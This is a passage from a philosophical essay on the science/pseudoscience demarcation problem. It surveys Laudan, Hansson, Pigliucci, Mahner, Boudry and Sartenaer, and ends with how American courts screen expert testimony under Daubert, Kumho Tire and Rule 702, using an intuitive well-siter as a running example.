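Laudan's replacement resembles the effectiveness view without the word "science", and it too is meant to tell people what to trust, but it gives a different answer about the well-siter. Someone who cares only about effectiveness asks whether her method works. Laudan asks whether we have substantial evidence for her claims, and if nobody has dug, we have none, even if she would be right at nineteen spots in twenty. Norman the clairvoyant fails for the same reason. Laudan's replacement is therefore closer to the demand for reasons, applied to claims one at a time. He also mentions beliefs that are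 "heuristically fertile", or useful as leads, and an untested feeling may well be useful in that way.

Paulon (2023), in *Pseudoscience Charges and the Demarcation Problem*, largely agrees with Laudan. He notes that people have called both the theory of climate change and its denial pseudoscience, and that the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz classed his own profession as a pseudoscience, along with alchemy and astrology. Paulon suggests asking what people use the word "pseudoscience" to do. He would still oppose flat-Earthers, but for holding wrong or unjustified beliefs.

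Hansson replied in 2024 that this changes only the label. If the lack of a common feature kept us from identifying pseudosciences, it would also keep us from identifying unjustified beliefs, since no one has found a feature common to those. Specialists have to do the same work to refute a claim whichever label they give it.

That seems right, but it also means a farmer who has the count of wet holes learns nothing more from the label "science". The label is most useful to people who can't examine the evidence, such as parents choosing a school, but it can also mislead them most easily.

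### Clusters and checklists

Laudan persuaded many of his colleagues. In a 1997 survey cited by Bárdos and Tuboly, 89 per cent of 176 members of the Philosophy of Science Association thought that no universal criterion separates science from non-science. Yet Pigliucci noted in 2013 that philosophers were still debating the question Laudan had supposedly settled.

Pigliucci treats science as a family-resemblance concept, but he thinks the distinction between science and the rest is still useful without a common essence. Bárdos and Tuboly describe his chart, which plots fields by their empirical knowledge and theoretical understanding. Evolutionary biology is high on both, and astrology is low on both. Psychology has plenty of data but no theory that all psychologists accept, while string theory has a developed theory but little data. The well-siter's method would start near astrology. If her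 neighbours recorded the results of a thousand holes, it would move towards psychology, even though her feeling had not changed. The chart measures how much people have found out, so it can't identify a method that works but that nobody has examined.

Martin Mahner prefers a checklist, which he applies to whole fields. Its ten items come from the philosopher Mario Bunge and include a trained research community, a society that tolerates free inquiry, up-to-date mathematics and a growing stock of tested knowledge. One possible rule is that a field is a science if it has any seven of the ten, which it can do in 176 ways:

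C(10,7) + C(10,8) + C(10,9) + C(10,10) = 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176

Any two such fields share at least four items, because each lacks at most three. But four fields may have no item common to all of them, so a group can belong together without an essence.

The seven-item rule even meets Laudan's demand for a necessary and sufficient condition, since having at least seven items is one. His demand for a difference in evidence is harder to meet, because a defender of the rule would have to explain why a field with seven items deserves more trust than one with six, and why a tolerant society should count for as much as tested knowledge. Mahner's main division is between fields that produce reliable knowledge, including crafts and everyday know-how, and fields that produce only the illusion of it. This suggests that the checklist is meant to detect reliability.

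The philosopher Gregory Dawes judges a theory by its evidence and internal structure, and by the social criterion of whether a scientific community working on the relevant problems takes it seriously. Even homeopaths have a journal with a major academic publisher, so he uses Merton's norms to tell scientific communities from imitations. If a scientific community excludes a theory, Dawes thinks we have some reason to call it pseudoscientific. That reason can't be conclusive, because Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, proposed in the 1910s, stayed on the fringe until the 1960s.

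Fasce (2017), in *What do we mean when we speak of pseudoscience?*, compared 21 attempts to demarcate science and found no progress since 1964. He also found that lists of criteria contained unnecessary or mutually contradictory items. In later work he argued that graded criteria settle nothing in practice. A funding agency has to decide whether to fund a project, and a scale does not show where the cutoff should be. Two people can also apply the same graded criterion and reach opposite decisions. The reply in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that agencies have no trouble with physics or homeopathy, and that in between they must use their judgement and will sometimes be wrong.

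This is a good answer to the worry about scales, because doctors and examiners routinely choose cut-offs on continuous scales. Disagreement between assessors is a bigger problem. If one gives parapsychology eight items out of ten and another gives it four, their scores depend more on the assessor than on the field. Philosophers could find out how often this happens by having many people score the same fields independently, much as Clearer Thinking compared astrologers who read the same facts.

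### Territory and quality

Maarten Boudry thinks philosophers have treated two separate questions as one. The territorial question is where science ends and mathematics, history or plumbing begins. The normative question is whether a field, such as astrology, deserves belief. Coyne and Pigliucci's disagreement about whether plumbers do science is territorial, and not much depends on it, because neither of them doubts that plumbers can find leaks. The mitre joint is a problem only for someone who wants to use one line to answer both questions, since a claim can fall outside science and still be sound.

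On the normative question, Boudry looks at how people create a false impression of good evidence. As Bárdos and Tuboly explain, he thinks that a theory can lack support in countless ways, but that its promoters have fewer ways to hide this. They may misuse technical terms, claim that the establishment is persecuting them or explain away every failure. Looking for these tactics is a practical way to catch impostors, but it doesn't help us assess a well-siter who says "try here" without giving a reason, since her method may be worthless even though she isn't hiding anything.

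Hansson's main complaint is that Laudan wanted a criterion for science that never changes. Laudan had said that the sciences have no "epistemic invariants", and Hansson takes "invariant" to mean unchanging over time. Since scientists keep correcting themselves, what counts as science has to change too, and a timeless criterion would be wrong. This complaint is only partly fair to Laudan. In the passage Hansson has in mind, Laudan compares present-day theories and remarks that some are well tested and some are not, so "invariant" there most naturally means a feature that all of them share.

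Hansson's own definition of science provides a better reply, because it compares each discipline only with other sources of information on the same subject. Cosmologists may be less sure of their claims than carpenters are of theirs, but nobody has more reliable information about the early universe. The variety that Laudan pointed to is therefore no objection to this definition. The drawback is that the best source on a subject may still be a poor one, which we would learn by asking Laudan's question about evidence but not from the label "science".

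### Defining and diagnosing

In 2025 Hansson proposed giving up the word "demarcation". The word first referred to the meridian that Pope Alexander VI chose in 1493 to divide the Americas between Spain and Portugal. Hansson thinks the picture of a border has misled philosophers in three ways. They looked for a test of pseudoscience that needs no special knowledge, because anyone can see which side of a border a place is on. They neglected the question of how pseudoscience differs from religion, fraud and honest mistakes, because a border separates two countries without describing either. And they expected no doubtful cases, because a border has no width.

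Hansson would have philosophers define pseudoscience and specialists diagnose it. Most people know what a bacterial disease is, but even a specialist physician may find it hard to tell whether a patient has one. In 1897 the British officer Henry McMahon made a similar distinction for borders, using "delimitation" for defining a border on paper and "demarcation" for marking it on the ground. In McMahon's terms, Hansson wants philosophers to delimit pseudoscience and specialists to demarcate it.

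It isn't always obvious who those people are. Astrologers know the most about astrology, so if we ask astronomers or psychologists instead, we must already have decided that astrologers are the wrong specialists. And not every diagnosis needs a specialist in the subject. Only climate scientists can say whether the sun is causing the present warming, but the well-siter's neighbours can judge her by counting the holes that reach water, as long as they know how to run a fair test.

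### Science as the strictest context

Sartenaer (2024), in *A Contextualist Solution to the Demarcation Problem*, proposes a different kind of line. He starts from contextualism, the view that whether we can truly say someone "knows" something depends on the context in which we say it. In a standard example, Hannah drives past a bank on a Friday and remembers that it was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If nothing depends on her being right, she can truly say she knows it will be open tomorrow. If she has an urgent bill to pay, and her wife points out that banks change their hours, she can truly say she doesn't know, even though her evidence is the same.

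Sartenaer adapts a condition from the philosopher Michael Blome-Tillmann. Put roughly, it is this:

A person "knows" that p in a context only if her evidence rules out every way p could be false that people in that context take seriously.

Sartenaer describes science as the context in which people take the largest number of possible errors seriously, apart from those only a sceptic would raise, such as the possibility that we are all brains in vats. Someone can know that it is 10.15 because a friend has looked at her watch. Jurors who need to know that a murder took place at 10.15 must also consider whether the witness is lying. The scientists who keep international time combine readings from atomic clocks in more than eighty laboratories. Pseudoscientists claim to meet the scientific standard but ignore possible errors that scientists take seriously.

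This is a fairly good description of how a well-siter would be tested. A neighbour who hears that she has found water may wonder only whether the story is true. A careful tester also has to rule out the possibilities that water is common in the area, that people dug deeper at her spots, and that dry holes were forgotten. The well-siter's feeling can't rule out any of these, however reliable it is.

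The ranking of contexts is less convincing. Sartenaer treats one context as stricter than another if people in it must consider errors that people in the other may ignore. But a court considers whether a witness has lied for money, while scientists reading a colleague's paper usually assume that she did not invent her data. Scientists, however, worry about tiny measurement errors that no jury would consider. Each context is then stricter in some respect, and perhaps none is the strictest.

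Bárdos and Tuboly conclude that no single, rigid criterion separates science from pseudoscience, and that it is hard to capture anything permanent even with a long list of criteria. They suggest looking at attitudes instead of methods, drawing on the philosopher Lee McIntyre, for whom people with a scientific attitude care about evidence and are willing to change their theories because of it. They admit that this is not a clean test either, since Samuel Hahnemann, the founder of homeopathy, collected plenty of data, and scientists often reject results from rival laboratories. McIntyre claims only that nobody without the attitude is doing science. The well-siter could have the attitude without knowing whether her method works, so learning that she has it would not help a farmer much in deciding where to dig.

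Bárdos and Tuboly also describe a more practical suggestion by David Resnik and Kevin Elliott, who think people making decisions usually need to know whether a piece of work is *good enough* for their purpose. One of their examples is a judge deciding whether a jury may hear about a study.

### Expert witnesses in American courts

Jurors can't easily tell a good expert from a bad one, so American judges first decide whether the jury may hear an expert. For much of the twentieth century, many judges followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a court excluded an early lie-detector test because specialists did not yet generally accept it. The Supreme Court replaced this rule in the federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, over their children's birth defects. No published study of human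 patients had found that the drug caused such defects. The families' experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data.

Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion told judges to ask whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid. It suggested several factors for them to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
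- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- how often it gives wrong results, and whether its users follow set standards
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

These factors draw on several rival definitions of science. Testability comes from Popper, the error rate concerns effectiveness, and peer review and acceptance concern the scientific community. Judges didn't have to say which factor makes something science, because Blackmun made none of them essential. He quoted Popper, which was odd because the Court wanted to know what a jury could rely on, and Popper denied that passing tests makes a theory even probable. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, wrote that he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its falsifiability, and suspected that some federal judges wouldn't either.

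*Daubert* dealt only with scientific evidence, but the rule it interpreted, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, also covers technical and other specialized knowledge. If only scientists had to show their methods were reliable, other experts could escape the test by saying they relied on experience.

The Court faced this problem in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). A tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan had blown out, and a passenger had died in the crash. The case against the tyre's maker depended on Dennis Carlson, an engineer who had worked for Michelin for ten years and judged tyres by sight and touch. The tyre's tread had separated from the layers beneath. Carlson held that this happens only when a tyre is defective or has been run underinflated or overloaded. He looked for four signs of misuse, such as heavier wear at the edges of the tread than in the middle, and blamed a defect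 if he found fewer than two. Carmichael's tyre was bald in places and had at least two badly repaired punctures. It showed all four signs to some degree, but Carlson considered none of them significant.

The trial judge excluded his testimony. An appeals court reversed that decision because Carlson was relying on experience rather than science. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that judges must check the reliability of every kind of expert testimony, partly because no clear line divides scientific knowledge from the other kinds. They may use whichever of the *Daubert* factors fit the case. He did not rule out trained intuition. He suggested that a judge assessing a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff might ask whether others in the trade would accept the tester's training. But he added that general acceptance within a discipline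 does not show that testimony is reliable if the discipline itself is unreliable, as astrology is.

The Court also faced a practical form of the generality problem, because it had to decide which method it was judging. It accepted that examining tyres by sight and touch may be reasonable in general, but asked whether Carlson could use that method to tell why this particular tyre had failed. He claimed to interpret very small differences in wear, yet he could not tell from the wear whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. Nothing in the record showed that other tyre experts used his two-sign rule.

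A 2000 amendment incorporated these decisions into Rule 702. The drafting committee explained that a witness who relies mainly on experience must show how that experience leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. A chick sexer might have trouble with the first requirement but could meet the second with records of which sex the chicks turned out to be.

Many judges continued to leave weaknesses in an expert's methods for the jury to weigh. A further amendment, in force since 1 December 2023, therefore states explicitly that the side calling the expert must show it is "more likely than not" that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. This burden already existed, but judges had often overlooked it. The committee also warned forensic examiners not to claim complete certainty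 when their methods are subjective, and advised judges to get an estimate of the error rate where they can.

Suppose a farmer sues a drilling company over a dry hole and calls the well-siter to testify that there was water a few yards away. The judge could rule on whether to admit her testimony without deciding whether she is a scientist. If her neighbours had kept a fair count of her results and she had clearly beaten the base rate, the farmer could at least argue that her method is reliable. Without such a count, he would have no evidence of its reliability, and the judge should exclude her testimony even if she was right about the water.
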